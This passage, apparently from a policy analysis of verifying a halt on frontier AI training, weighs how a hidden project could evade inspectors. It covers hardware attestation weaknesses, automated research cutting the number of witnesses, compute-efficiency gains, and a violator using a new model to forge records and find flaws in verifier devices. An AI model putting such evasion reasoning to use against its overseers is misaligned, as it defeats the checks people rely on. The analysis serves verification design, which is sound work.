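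Verifiers can respond by changing the signature method. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. The change will be harder for chips whose signature method is fixed in the hardware, which may need a separate device attached. A device that accepts updates is easier to repair, but whoever controls the updates could use them to make it report false information. Chip counts and direct measurements of power and heat would be unaffected if inspectors took the readings themselves.

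### AI research with fewer people

Automated research may be the most important advantage for a hider. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. People also supervised the work, so Claude could not necessarily have replaced a quarter of the company's researchers. But if the trend continues, a hidden project could need far fewer researchers.

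Pruet and colleagues point out that scientific progress has always needed people, which gave rival states some view of each other's work. They warn that discoveries made inside a small data centre may be "essentially impossible" for an adversary to see from outside.

How much the number of witnesses matters depends on how likely each one is to talk. The table shows the chance that at least one witness exposes a project within five years, assuming witnesses act independently.

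| Yearly chance that each person exposes the project | 500 staff | 50 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 92% | 22% |
| 1 in 40,000 | 6% | 0.6% |

The second row uses the rough upper estimate of how likely people are to talk, taken from Iraq's nuclear programme. If people are that unlikely to talk, the verifier could never have relied on informants, so it loses little from automation. It loses far more if AI researchers are more willing to talk than Iraqi nuclear workers were.

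AI would also replace researchers before it replaced builders, guards and repair crews. A project with 80,000 chips would therefore still have many witnesses, though one with 80 chips would have very few.

Automated research could also find training methods that need fewer chips. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year instead of threefold, the number of chips needed for a task that now takes 10,000 would fall to 14 in less than three years, rather than in six years. The hider would benefit even if someone else made the discovery, as long as it leaked.

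A hidden project would have more trouble making such discoveries itself, because AIs that do research need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. Forethought cites a slightly lower figure of five. If each tenfold cut slows progress sixfold, Plan A's hidden project would progress about 60 times more slowly than the open developers instead of 40, with a range from 18 to 120.

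Under a halt, the hidden project would have no faster competitor. It might also rediscover methods that others already knew but kept secret. Pruet and colleagues note that a good enough AI could work out technological secrets without stealing them, because the answers depend on facts about the physical world. A ban on publishing dangerous algorithms would then cause a shorter delay than when only people can do the research.

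### Who would have the better AI

Under a halt, a verifier that keeps to the agreed limits would not immediately fall behind a violator that ignores them. Until the hidden project completed a successful forbidden training run, it would have to rely on models that existed when the agreement began, and the verifier could use those too.

The verifier could also run many more copies of its AI than a hidden project could. Just 0.1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 would be about 20,000 H100-equivalents, twice what a hidden project with 10,000 would have. The limits would also hardly affect specialised tools, such as programs that classify satellite images, because these usually take far less than 10^22 FLOP to train.

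After a first successful training run, the violator could use its new model to forge records, look for flaws in the verifier's devices and design a better successor. Detection would then become harder as the project became more dangerous, which is another reason to concentrate on finding the chips before training starts.

Under Plan A, the verifier should keep its advantage for longer, because lawful developers would continue to improve their models with about 200 times the hidden project's compute. The violator might still catch up by stealing a model or using a forbidden method that worked much better than the permitted ones.

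The parties would also have to agree on which models the verifier may use. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses with models that were not available to the public. If American agencies could use such models and Chinese agencies could not, China would have reason to fear that the United States was better at both searching and hiding. Giving a joint inspectorate access to the best models would reduce that fear, but it would also give a possible violator access to them.
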